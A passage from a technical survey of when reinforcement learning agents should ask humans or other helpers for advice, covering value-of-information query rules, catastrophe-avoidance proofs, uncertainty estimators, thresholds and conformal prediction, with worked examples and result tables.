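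Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. Their rule is to keep asking while

c · m < α · L

where *m* is that number of answers, *L* is the expected total loss from committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds, and α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to ask. They estimate *m* as

m = 2 · ((T + 1) · gap)², rounded up

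using the rival arm for which this is smallest, where *T* is the number of times the agent has observed that arm and the gap is the difference between the two estimated averages. For arms A and B, *m* is 2 · (11 · 0.2)², or 10 after rounding. At a price of 2, changing the agent's mind costs 20. Suppose the agent expects to lose 0.02 per round by committing to A, because B might really be the better arm. With α = 1, it should keep asking if more than 1,000 rounds remain and otherwise commit.

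In tests over 10,000 rounds at prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the price changed. Two of the alternatives did not take the price into account, and each did badly at one of the two prices.

### When uncertainty has no value

In a task with many states, the agent has to decide which rewards are worth asking about. The next rule from Krueger and colleagues sets a number of queries for each pair of state *s* and action *a*:

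N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

*E* is the number of episodes left, and *k* controls how readily the agent asks. VOI is the value of knowing the reward R(s, a) exactly. To estimate it, the agent takes the expected return of the best policy it could choose if it knew that reward and subtracts the expected return of the policy it would choose without knowing it. If the difference is 0.01 per episode, 4,000 episodes remain and the price of a query is 10, then *k* = 1 gives four queries.

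The rule was tested in an environment called long-Y, a corridor that splits into two branches at the far end. The agent starts each run equally uncertain about the reward of every state. Every policy passes through the corridor, so the corridor's rewards add the same amount to every policy's return. The agent's uncertainty about these rewards is epistemic, but reducing it can't change which branch is best, so their value of information (VOI) is zero. Only the two end states are worth asking about. An agent that asks wherever its uncertainty is high would use most of its questions in the corridor.

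Knowing the reward at either end is valuable. The agent's initial belief about each reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it knows the reward at one end, it can go there when the reward is positive and to the other end when it is negative, which gains about 0.40 per episode on average. With 4,096 episodes and a price of 10 per query, the formula at *k* = 1 initially allows about 163 queries for that end. Their total price would equal the total gain from perfect knowledge, leaving no net benefit. The agent recalculates as it learns, but *k* = 1 is still a generous setting.

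The experiments fit this reading. In long-Y, the VOI rules did better than rules that treat all states alike. In a second environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the VOI rules earned higher returns but asked so many questions that they did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues suggest a smaller *k*. Never asking did remarkably well in the chain when the price per question was higher. The researchers caution that their tests aren't a rigorous evaluation.

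Asking first and then stopping is also more complicated when there are several states. The agent can observe how its actions move it between states without asking the human, so it may do best to explore first and ask only once it knows which states its choices can affect.

Schulze and Evans tried to calculate more accurately how much asking is worth by running 200,000 simulations of possible futures before each decision. A question helps only if the agent uses the answer well for many steps afterwards, and most simulated futures don't include this, so their first version almost never asked, even in a two-armed bandit. The improved version, BAMCP++, adds a learner that works out good behaviour within each simulation. They compared it with an agent that asks about each action the first few times it tries it, and with a version of the mind-changing rule. In the "late fork" tasks, only the last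 of five decisions offers a real choice. In the "early fork" tasks, the choice comes first and all later rewards depend on it. Each query subtracted 0.5 from the return, and the table gives average returns after this deduction.

| Task (highest possible return) | BAMCP++ | First few tries | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fork, 30 episodes (30) | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes (50) | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
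| Early fork, 30 episodes (30) | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes (50) | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ did best where only one decision mattered and the run was short. In longer runs, a simple rule of asking early did better, because there was more time to make up for useless questions and BAMCP++'s simulations covered a smaller share of the possible futures. BAMCP++ also had the highest average score on a set of 25 random tasks, with 60.2 against 55.7 and 48.5 for two other methods. The value of information is the right quantity to compare with the price of a question, but an agent that estimates it poorly can do worse than one that asks a fixed number of questions.

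### How few questions are enough

Another line of theory proves an upper limit on the number of queries instead of setting a price. In Kong and Yang's *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (NeurIPS 2022), the agent first explores without any reward. It then picks a small set of the states and actions it has seen and asks a human to label each as good or bad. It learns a reward function from the labels and works out a policy from the data it already has.

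The agent chooses questions one at a time. It considers all the models of the human's answers that make roughly the same predictions for the questions already chosen, then adds the question on which those models' predictions differ most. It doesn't need any answers while choosing, so the human can label the whole set in one session and avoid most of the effort of switching between tasks.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most proportional to

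H · D² / Δ²

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *D* measures how complicated the human's pattern of answers can be, and Δ is now the teacher's margin: for every question, the more likely answer has a probability above 0.5 + Δ. For a simple linear model, *D* is roughly the number of features. The target accuracy ε is missing from the formula. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so once the agent's estimate of how the human would answer is close enough, rounding gives exactly the right reward and no error remains. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a number of reward observations that grows as 1/ε². Kong and Yang's agent still needs that many steps in the environment, but it doesn't need a human for them.

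The result depends on strong assumptions about the teacher. The teacher's errors have to be random and independent, so a person who misjudges the same kind of grasp every time will teach the agent the wrong reward. No question can be borderline, because the margin applies to every state and action. The agent must also start with a family of models that includes the human's true pattern of answers.

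The limit is of little use for forecasting human work. With 20 steps, *D* = 10 and a teacher who is right at least 80% of the time, the formula gives about 22,000 questions before constants and logarithms. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, it gives 800,000. The agent in Kong and Yang's small simulation needed far fewer. It came within 0.02 of the best policy after about 70 questions and within 0.01 after about 150. With questions chosen at random, it needed about 200 to come within 0.02. The number of questions therefore depended on the target accuracy in practice. This is consistent with the proof, because the limit covers the number needed to learn every relevant reward correctly.

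The procedure also allows the same number of questions for each step of the episode, hence the factor *H*. In long-Y, it would ask as many questions about the corridor as about the two ends. The limit applies to learning the reward function, and an agent that only needs a good policy can sometimes ask far fewer questions.

### Asking to avoid disaster

An agent can't always make up for a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. An agent learning alone can't guarantee a good result, however long it trains. Human help makes success possible here, whereas in the earlier problems it mainly made learning faster.

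*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can eventually stop asking. It treats the reward in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product over all rounds is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees these probabilities and can only ask a mentor which action to take. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

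Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks in at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it has to guess there. In their construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of about 1 in 40,000. Over the whole run, the agent's chance of survival is below 1 in 10,000, while the mentor always survives.

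The positive result therefore restricts the mentor. The mentor follows one fixed policy, which needn't be the best one, from a family that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. An action that the mentor recommends in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned. It asks at random now and then, and it also asks whenever its intended action has no support from a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If *n* is now the number of features that describe a situation and *T* the number of rounds, then, leaving out other factors,

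regret grows as T^(−1/(2n+1))

queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret falls to zero and so does the share of rounds with a query, but the number of features determines how fast:

| Features | Regret after a million rounds | Share of rounds with a query after a million rounds | Rounds until that share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10^10 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10^42 |

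These figures are optimistic because they leave out a logarithm and several constants that appear in the full formulas. With the logarithm included and all the constants set to 1, the limit on queries exceeds the number of rounds even in the one-feature case. The algorithm may make far fewer queries than its limit, but a builder can't use the proof to plan a person's hours. The rule for when to ask is more useful in practice, because it needs only a measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones, which an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply.

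The 2025 paper extends the result to tasks in which actions change later states, some changes are permanent, and the agent also has to earn reward. It may contain the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor in such a setting, with unlimited states and no resets, while its rate of asking falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues compare it with two 2019 papers, one by Maillard and co-authors and one by Kosoy. Both assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

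In the new result, the limit on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring other factors. After a million steps, the limit on the average shortfall per step is about 0.03 with one feature and 0.53 with ten. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.53 is a weak guarantee.

The method in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) needs no measure of similarity. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It hands the decision to the mentor if that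 value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. The rule is similar to using the value of information, since the agent asks more often when the mentor might do much better.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It can also avoid causing a type of event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described it to the agent. Saunders and colleagues' proposal to let the human rest would need such a guarantee. Cohen and Hutter also see a weakness in relying on a person to step in, because someone who would never cause a certain disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to it.

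The guarantee assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and it doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / w

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular model, identical to the real world except that all reward stops after the event. If *w* is one in a billion, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than one in 100 billion. Such an agent takes almost every world it can imagine seriously, and the theory gives no limit on how long it will go on asking. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period under the mentor's control, which could make *w* much larger. They prove no bounds for a finite number of steps, and the calculation is feasible only when the set of possible worlds is very simple.

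## Measuring uncertainty and setting the trigger

The value of information is hard to calculate, so most agents that ask for help use a simpler signal, usually a measure of uncertainty. The trigger is the rule that turns this signal into a decision to ask. The signal affects when the agent asks, and the trigger mainly affects how many questions the person gets.

### Disagreement between models

The cheapest signal is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, which Clouse's rule uses. The agent already has these numbers, but they don't show how much data lies behind them. An ensemble gives some idea of this. The builder trains several networks on the same task, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The networks tend to agree where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little. In Da Silva and colleagues' method, the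 uncertainty of a state is the variance of the networks' Q-values, averaged over the actions:

u(s) = average over actions of Var[Q_1(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)]

Suppose five networks score two ways of gripping a cube, from the left or from the right, when the cube is in position A and when it is in position B.

| Network | A: left | A: right | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
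| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The gap between the mean values is 0.1 in both positions, so Clouse's rule gives the same result in each. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.022 in A and 0.08 in B, so with a threshold of 0.05 the arm asks only in B. But in B every network rates the left grip higher by the same margin, and their estimates differ only on how well the grasp will go. In A, three networks rate the left grip higher and two the right, so advice is more likely to change what the arm does. The variance of the difference between the two actions' values is 0.06 in A and 0 in B, so a trigger based on it would favor asking in A.

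Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) make the same point in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a familiar state can be worth asking about if a small change in the values would change the action.

The main drawback of an ensemble is that it requires training several networks instead of one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five, seven or ten networks and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten. The networks usually share a design and learn from the same experience, so they can make the same mistake, which keeps their disagreement low even though they are wrong. Disagreement can also measure uncertainty in reward models, where it can help choose which clips to show a person.

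### Estimates from a single network

Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of a network's units at random. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, leave it on while the agent acts. They run each observation through the network 100 times and compare the resulting action probabilities. If p_i is the set of probabilities from pass *i* and p̄ is their average, then

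epistemic = average over passes of Σ p_i(a) · log[p_i(a) / p̄(a)]

aleatoric = average over passes of −Σ p_i(a) · log p_i(a)

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and two passes. If both passes give each action a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is log 2, or 0.69. If one pass gives all the probability to left and the other gives it all to right, the epistemic part is 0.69 and the aleatoric part is 0. Monteiro and colleagues' agent asks when the sum of the two parts exceeds a threshold. The sum is 0.69 in both cases, so the trigger treats them the same. Monteiro and colleagues include the aleatoric part because, they argue, a helper with general knowledge can break ties. However, as with Clouse's rule, an even split may only mean that both actions are equally good.

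The agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid while avoiding holes, and a language model helps it. On maps of the size it trained on, the agent did not consistently do better with help than alone. On maps of a different size, the agent with help scored up to 0.95 out of a possible 1.

Dropout requires only one network, but its repeated passes slow each decision, and it can make Q-values unstable during training. In *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) trained a separate dropout network alongside the agent's main one to avoid this instability, and used ten passes.

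Noisy networks make the estimate in one pass. Each weight in the final layer has a learned average and a learned amount of noise, σ, which the agent uses to explore. As Ilhan and colleagues set out, the variance of a Q-value follows directly from the noise:

Var[Q(s, a)] = Σ φ_i(s)² · σ_i² + σ_0²

Here φ_i(s) are the features that the earlier layers extract from the state, σ_i is the noise in the weight on each feature for action *a*, and σ_0 is the noise in the constant term. If two features have values of 1 and 2, their weights have noise of 0.1 and 0.2, and the constant term has noise of 0.1, the variance is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.18. The agent uses the variance of its preferred action as its uncertainty. This takes little computation, but it only works if the agent has noisy layers. Training also tends to shrink the noise as the agent settles on a policy, whether or not the policy is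 good.

A network can also estimate how much evidence it has. In a 2020 experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, a network learned from good-or-bad judgements of a robot's actions. For each action it produced two numbers, the evidence that the action is good, e_g, and the evidence that it is bad, e_b:

probability that the action is good = (e_g + 1) / (e_g + e_b + 2)

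confidence = (e_g + e_b) / (e_g + e_b + 2)

With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the confidence is 0. With 40 units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5 but the confidence is 0.98. The agent can therefore distinguish an untested action from one that people have judged often and inconsistently. It asks a human when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A network estimates the amount of evidence, and the estimate can be too high in states unlike those in training.

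Wang and colleagues tested this selective method on a simulated arm that had to reach around an obstacle, with simulated judgements that were right 60% or 70% of the time. When the arm instead asked about every action, with the same number of judgements, its learned policy performed 55% and 43% worse, respectively. The arm returned to its starting point after each collision, so constant asking used up judgements on the path to the obstacle, which it already knew. They also tested the selective method with six people, using a classifier to read their judgements from brain signals. The method helped the arm learn with four of them. For the other two, the classifier was right only about 51% of the time, and the feedback was too noisy to use.

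### Novelty

Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar a state is. It uses two small networks with random starting weights. One, G, never changes. The other, Ĝ, learns to reproduce G's output on the states the agent meets, and the remaining error measures novelty:

novelty(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

The error is large for states unlike any that Ĝ has trained on, and it shrinks as similar states recur. Measuring it adds little computation, and the agent's own network needs no special design. But the error reflects the whole state and ignores the choice of action. A cube of a new colour may look novel even if the usual grip works, and a flickering light could repeatedly make a familiar table look new.

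Ilhan and colleagues changed the training of Ĝ to use only states in which the teacher gave advice, so its error measures how new the advice would be. A state that the agent has visited many times without advice still counts as new.

### Variance of the return

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the return varies when the agent acts alone. Their method, HULA, learns the average squared return, M, alongside the Q-function. If R is the return from this step and R′ the return from the next one, then R = r + γR′, and squaring both sides gives r² + 2γ·r·R′ + γ²·R′². The agent can therefore update M after every step, much as it updates Q:

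M(s, a) ← (1 − α)·M(s, a) + α·[r² + 2γ·r·Q(s′, a′) + γ²·M(s′, a′)]

variance of the return = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here a′ is the action with the highest value in the next state. HULA needs one extra table or network but no human help during training. After training, the agent asks for help whenever the variance reaches a threshold.

For a final grasp that succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1, both Q and M are 0.8, so the variance is M − Q² = 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so it would be a poor reason to ask during learning, but HULA asks to avoid a bad outcome. One weakness of using variance is that the arm doesn't ask for help with a grasp that always fails, because its variance is 0.

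Singi and colleagues tested HULA on grid maps with a program as the expert. On two maps, the agent's moves worked as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, while the expert's moves always worked. Calling the expert therefore removed the randomness, but a person advising a robot on a slippery floor couldn't stop it from slipping. On a third map, the agent saw only the five-by-five patch around it, and some places looked identical. The expert saw the whole map, which is closer to the advantage a human operator might have.

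HULA was compared with an agent that could call the expert during training but was penalized for each call. On the map with traps, the two did about equally well when they made the same number of calls after training. On the map with a shortcut, the penalized agent earned more because it learned to head for places where the expert would help it through, while HULA avoided them. When the agents saw only part of the map, HULA did better with limits of more than two and up to eight calls, and about the same when both had enough help. On the first two maps, each penalized agent used about 70,000 expert calls during training. Changing how often it asked meant retraining it with a different penalty, whereas with HULA the builder only has to change the threshold.

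HULA's variance estimates were good but not exact. Of the ten states with the highest true variance, it identified eight on the trap map, six on the shortcut map and seven on the partly visible map. On the shortcut map it found only one of the top five, so if it could ask the human only a few times, it could ask in the wrong states.

### Comparing the estimators

Nuttall compared an ensemble, dropout and a variance network on four standard control tasks. A variance network outputs an average and a variance for each Q-value. It learns the variance from the spread of the training targets, and this variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. The teacher was a trained program that could give up to 2,000 pieces of advice, and each condition had 15 runs. The table gives the total score over training, where higher is better.

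| Task | No advice | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 |

The variance network's lead was statistically significant in Cartpole and Acrobot. In the other two tasks it did about as well as the ensemble. Dropout came last of the three in every task.

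The variance network did well even though it measures aleatoric uncertainty and movement in the first three tasks isn't random. It was probably responding partly to the agent's own changing estimates. The timing of advice also differed greatly between methods. In Cartpole, with the same threshold for all three, the agent using dropout spent all its advice in the first 25 episodes, while the one using the ensemble asked for almost none before episode 30. The agent using the variance network had used about 400 pieces of advice by episode 100. The scores therefore partly reflect how well each method's scale suited the threshold. The comparison also lacked an agent that asked at random, so the results don't show how much the uncertainty estimates themselves contributed.

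Nuttall also checked whether the estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. None of the methods gave well-calibrated estimates of Q-values, and most underestimated the uncertainty. This may matter less for a trigger, because the estimates only have to rank the states correctly, unless the agent compares the uncertainty with a price. For example, if every estimate is half as large as it should be, halving the threshold leads to exactly the same questions.

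More recent studies often compare an uncertainty trigger with other kinds of trigger. For example, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports intervention rates on a task with a cup of 0.16 with ensemble disagreement, 0.10 when a person decided when to step in, and 0.06 with its own method.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, but the right value depends on the signal and the task. Ilhan and colleagues tuned thresholds for five simplified Atari games, and the thresholds for ordinary state novelty ranged from 0.0025 to 0.1. The right value can also change during training. In Nuttall's Cartpole runs, the uncertainty measured by dropout kept rising even as the agent mastered the task. Cai and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds because they don't adapt as the agent's policy changes.

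If the threshold is too low, the agent asks for help almost constantly. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, one agent asked a language model for advice when the agent's epistemic uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This happened in almost every state, so the agent followed the model's advice nearly all the time. Much of the advice was poor, and the agent earned less reward than one that never asked.

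The threshold should depend on how reliable the helper is. Monteiro and colleagues used language models as helpers and searched for the best threshold for each model and map size. Their uncertainty measure can't exceed 1.39 when there are four possible moves. Mid-sized models needed thresholds above 0.9 to suppress unreliable advice. With the largest model, the best threshold found on one map was 0.12, and the agent asked at nearly every step while still earning a reward of 0.89.

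Ilhan and colleagues avoid a sharp cut-off by asking with a probability equal to the novelty divided by the threshold, capped at 1. If the threshold is 0.001, a novelty of 0.0005 gives a 50% chance of asking.

A threshold based on rank doesn't depend on the scale of the uncertainty values. Suppose the agent will train for 50,000 steps and can ask 2,000 questions, or one every 25 steps on average. It can store its last 1,000 uncertainty values and ask when the current one is higher than 960 of them. If the distribution of values stays the same, it will ask about 2,000 questions. It will ask on more than 4% of steps if uncertainty rises steadily, and on fewer if it falls. The agent also never stops asking by itself, because some steps always rank in the top 4%. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds similarly, to meet a target rate of takeovers.

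Nuttall's version adjusts the threshold according to the agent's progress. At first, the agent asks when its uncertainty is higher than 75% of recent values. That percentage rises by five points when the latest episode's return matches or beats the recent average, and falls by five when it doesn't. It stays between about 50% and 100%. With dropout in Cartpole, this reduced the number of questions by a third. Across the tasks, total scores were broadly similar to those with a fixed threshold, though the Lunar Lander results varied widely. The variance network's score there rose from 1,967 to 3,227, while the ensemble's fell from 1,992 to 934. A struggling agent also asks more often under this rule, up to about half the time, so it can use up a small budget quickly.

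### Waiting and handing back control

A budget doesn't stop the agent from asking many questions in quick succession. If a robot takes ten steps a second and its uncertainty stays high for three seconds, a simple threshold produces 30 nearly identical questions. A minimum wait of five seconds between questions reduces them to one. The wait can block an urgent question, so a robot that might cause damage should stop while it waits. Ghose and colleagues' falling penalty for asking has a similar effect but still lets a very uncertain robot ask early.

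Takeovers also need a rule for returning control to the robot. Suppose the human takes control when uncertainty is above 0.6, and the next six values are 0.65, 0.58, 0.62, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.28. If control returns to the robot whenever the value drops below 0.6, there are three takeovers of one step each. If control returns only when the value drops below 0.3, there is one takeover of five steps. With a switching delay of 15 steps, the burden formula gives 3 · (15 + 1) = 48 with one threshold and 1 · (15 + 5) = 20 with two. The second rule requires five human actions instead of three but places less burden on the human, a pattern also seen in the fabric-folding experiment.

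The agent can't always measure its own uncertainty reliably while a human is acting. This is one reason to return control when the agent's proposed action is close enough to the human's, as Cai and colleagues and LazyDAgger do. Fixing the length of each takeover is simpler. In AGSA, the method Xue, An and Yan present in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, each takeover lasts four steps, and the agent has to act for at least one step before it can ask again. Extending the takeovers to ten steps reduced the average score in a simulated hopping task from 94 to 31. Xue and colleagues suggest that longer takeovers produce data less like the agent's own and give an imperfect human more chances to end the attempt early.

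### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of a given type of error within a chosen limit. Suppose a builder wants a robot to ask for help in at least 90% of the situations where it would otherwise fail. The builder records the robot's uncertainty in 99 situations where it did fail, sorts the values and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If the next failure comes from the same process as the recorded ones, its uncertainty is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10 in 100 chance of falling below the threshold, in which case the robot doesn't ask for help.

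The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty measure is poor, but a poor measure makes the robot ask many unnecessary questions. If the measure is no higher before failures than at other times, the robot will ask on about 90% of its steps. The guarantee is also an average over all failures, so the robot could catch every common failure and miss all the rare ones.

The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the recorded cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Reinforcement learning usually violates it because the agent's policy changes as it learns, successive steps resemble each other, and each answer can affect which states come next. It is more plausible when a trained robot with a fixed policy does the same job under the same conditions. During training, the builder would have to keep collecting new calibration cases.

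Shihab and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the value of a question. Their controller predicts the helper's possible answers and estimates how much return the agent would gain if it asked. Past errors in this estimate give a safety margin, and the controller asks only if

estimated gain − margin ≥ price of the question

The full guarantee requires the margin to hold at every decision in the test at once. For the total chance of an error over 3,600 decisions to stay below 10%, the chance at each decision can be only 1 in 36,000, and a finite margin at that level requires about 36,000 calibration cases. In the experiments, the guaranteed margin was about 2.14, more than any question could be worth, so the agent never asked.

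A smaller margin without the full guarantee worked better. When the task was to go to an object in a simulated room, the agent's return was about 0.03 higher than with never asking. It made 75 to 82 calls over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. A second task showed no measurable gain. Calibrating separately for different groups of cases raised the share of relevant errors within the margin from 47% to 85%, still below the 90% target. An agent that used the same number of calls early on did about as well, so the calculation seems to have helped mainly by limiting how often the agent asked.

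### When low uncertainty is misleading

An agent can be certain and wrong. Before it earns its first reward, the networks in its ensemble may all predict that every action is worth nothing. Disagreement can also be low early on because the networks haven't learned enough to differ. In Nuttall's tests, an agent using an ensemble hardly asked for advice in the first 30 episodes of Cartpole or the first 50 of Acrobot, when it most needed help.

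Ilhan and colleagues tested a related problem by making the teacher unavailable for the first quarter of training. By the time the teacher became available, the student had often settled on a poor policy and its uncertainty had fallen, so it tended not to ask for advice. Their measure of advice novelty avoids this problem.

A robot can also need help when it has little epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an arm has tried 25 times to lift a cube from the edge of a table and dropped it in about 90% of those attempts. The standard error of its estimated success rate is only about 0.06, so it has little epistemic uncertainty left, but it will probably drop the cube again. Under Rigter and colleagues' rule, which includes a penalty for failures, the arm would ask for help.

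Xue and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be low in dangerous regions after a few visits. Their direct evidence is a single simulated drive in which uncertainty was unlikely to trigger a request for help, even though the car was pointing the wrong way. They attribute this error to the link between the uncertainty measure and the complexity of the surroundings, so the example doesn't establish that a few visits are enough to make uncertainty low in a dangerous region.

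Xue and colleagues' method, AGSA, trains a second agent to decide when to ask. After each takeover, the human judges whether the request was justified and whether the takeover went better than the previous one. The second agent learns the long-term value of asking and of carrying on, and it asks when asking has the higher value. They then replaced this trigger with ensemble disagreement or with a model that predicts failure. The teachers were programs of three skill levels, and the table gives the learning agent's average final score.

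| Simulated robot | Ensemble disagreement | Predicted failure | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 81 | 90 | 94 |
| Walker2d | 18 | 6 | 118 |
| HalfCheetah | 22 | 77 | 87 |

The trigger made a large difference for two of the three robots, but this experiment exaggerates the effect of timing alone. The learning agent receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each request and 0 otherwise, so with a bad trigger it also learns the wrong task.

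A driving experiment with college students gave a similar ranking. People were involved in 86.5% of the 20,000 steps with an ensemble trigger and 39.5% with AGSA. The agent trained with the ensemble trigger never completed a test drive, while the one trained with AGSA completed 40% of them. The trigger alone does not explain the difference, because the ensemble method learned by imitation, while AGSA used reinforcement learning and extra human judgements. Each method had three runs.

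### Noise and delay

Random outcomes can make an ensemble's networks disagree, just as a lack of practice can. If five networks each learn from a different 20 attempts at a grip that works 80% of the time, their estimates will typically differ by about 0.09, whereas they will agree if the grip always works. The ensemble may therefore trigger more questions about the slippery cube, even though the arm has practised both grips equally.

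Many deep reinforcement learning agents store recent experience in a replay memory and train on random samples from it, which delays learning from new experience. In Ilhan and colleagues' grid task, the memory held up to 10,000 steps, and the agent trained on 32 of them at every second step. Once the memory is full, the agent first trains on a new experience about 625 steps after storing it, on average, which is longer than 12 full episodes. With the larger memory they used for the Atari games, the delay is about 6,250 steps. If the uncertainty estimate is trained on the same samples, it can stay high throughout the delay, and the agent may ask again about a state that the teacher has already covered.

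Ilhan and colleagues describe this problem but don't test how much it matters. They avoid it by updating the novelty measure right after each piece of advice. A builder using another measure could store the answered states and skip questions about similar ones for a while.

### Predicted failure and stalled progress

An agent can also estimate directly whether it will need help. *INSIGHT* (2025) does this for a robot controlled by a model that produces actions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. It calculates several measures of uncertainty for each token, and a second network learns to convert them into a probability that the robot needs help. Such a network can learn which patterns of uncertainty tend to come before trouble, but it needs labelled examples. It can also miss new kinds of failure and copy the habits of the people who supplied the labels. In Xue and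 colleagues' example drive, a model trained on human interventions was likely to ask for help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near danger.

Progress is another possible signal. The cube-picking arm asked for help when its learning stalled or went backwards. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead tracks progress within a single attempt, using a general-purpose reward model to estimate it, and a person takes over when the estimate activates the trigger. The paper compares this method with triggers based on novelty, risk, uncertainty and predicted failure. A progress signal can detect a robot that is confidently doing something useless, such as hovering beside the cube. It gives less protection against sudden accidents, because a robot carrying a glass may make good progress until it drops the glass.

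## Asking for advice in simulated tasks

Simulated tasks allow the most direct comparison of the regimes, because researchers can train the same agent many times and change only the rule for asking. The agent earns its reward from the task, and the teacher is usually a program that already performs the task fairly well. This program answers instantly and without fatigue, so these experiments measure the number of questions rather than a person's time.

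Most of them also don't test constant help. The cube-picking experiment is the only one discussed here in which the teacher answered at every step throughout training. The others usually test early asking instead, in which the agent asks at every step until its budget runs out.

### The cube-picking arm at other prices

In Muraleedharan and Anamika J H's experiment, a robot arm reached 100% success with constant, random or selective help, and 61% without help. Constant help used 26.6% of the query budget, random help 12.6% and selective help 13.2%. The selective rule, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress such as the average return or the distance to the cube. The arm asks for help when this measure falls by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It then has to wait for a cooldown period before asking again. Whenever it asks, it carries out the teacher's action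 and adds the teacher's feedback to its reward. The experiment doesn't show how much the action and the feedback each contributed.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H recommend waiting for one to two times the length of a typical attempt before treating progress as stalled, and adjusting the cooldown until the average number of questions fits the budget. An attempt in this task can end after a step or two, so with those settings the arm may ask at nearly regular intervals. That would help explain why the rule did no better than random asking.

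With the paper's penalty of 0.05 per query, constant help had the highest return. Adding the penalties back gives returns of about 198.5 for constant help, 196.6 for random asking and 192.4 for the selective rule, with 1.33, 0.63 and 0.66 queries per attempt. If the three strategies behaved the same way under other penalties, constant help would stay ahead until the penalty reached about 2.6 per query, more than 50 times the paper's value. Above that, random asking would be best. The selective rule would not be best at any penalty, because it asked slightly more often than random asking and had a slightly lower return.

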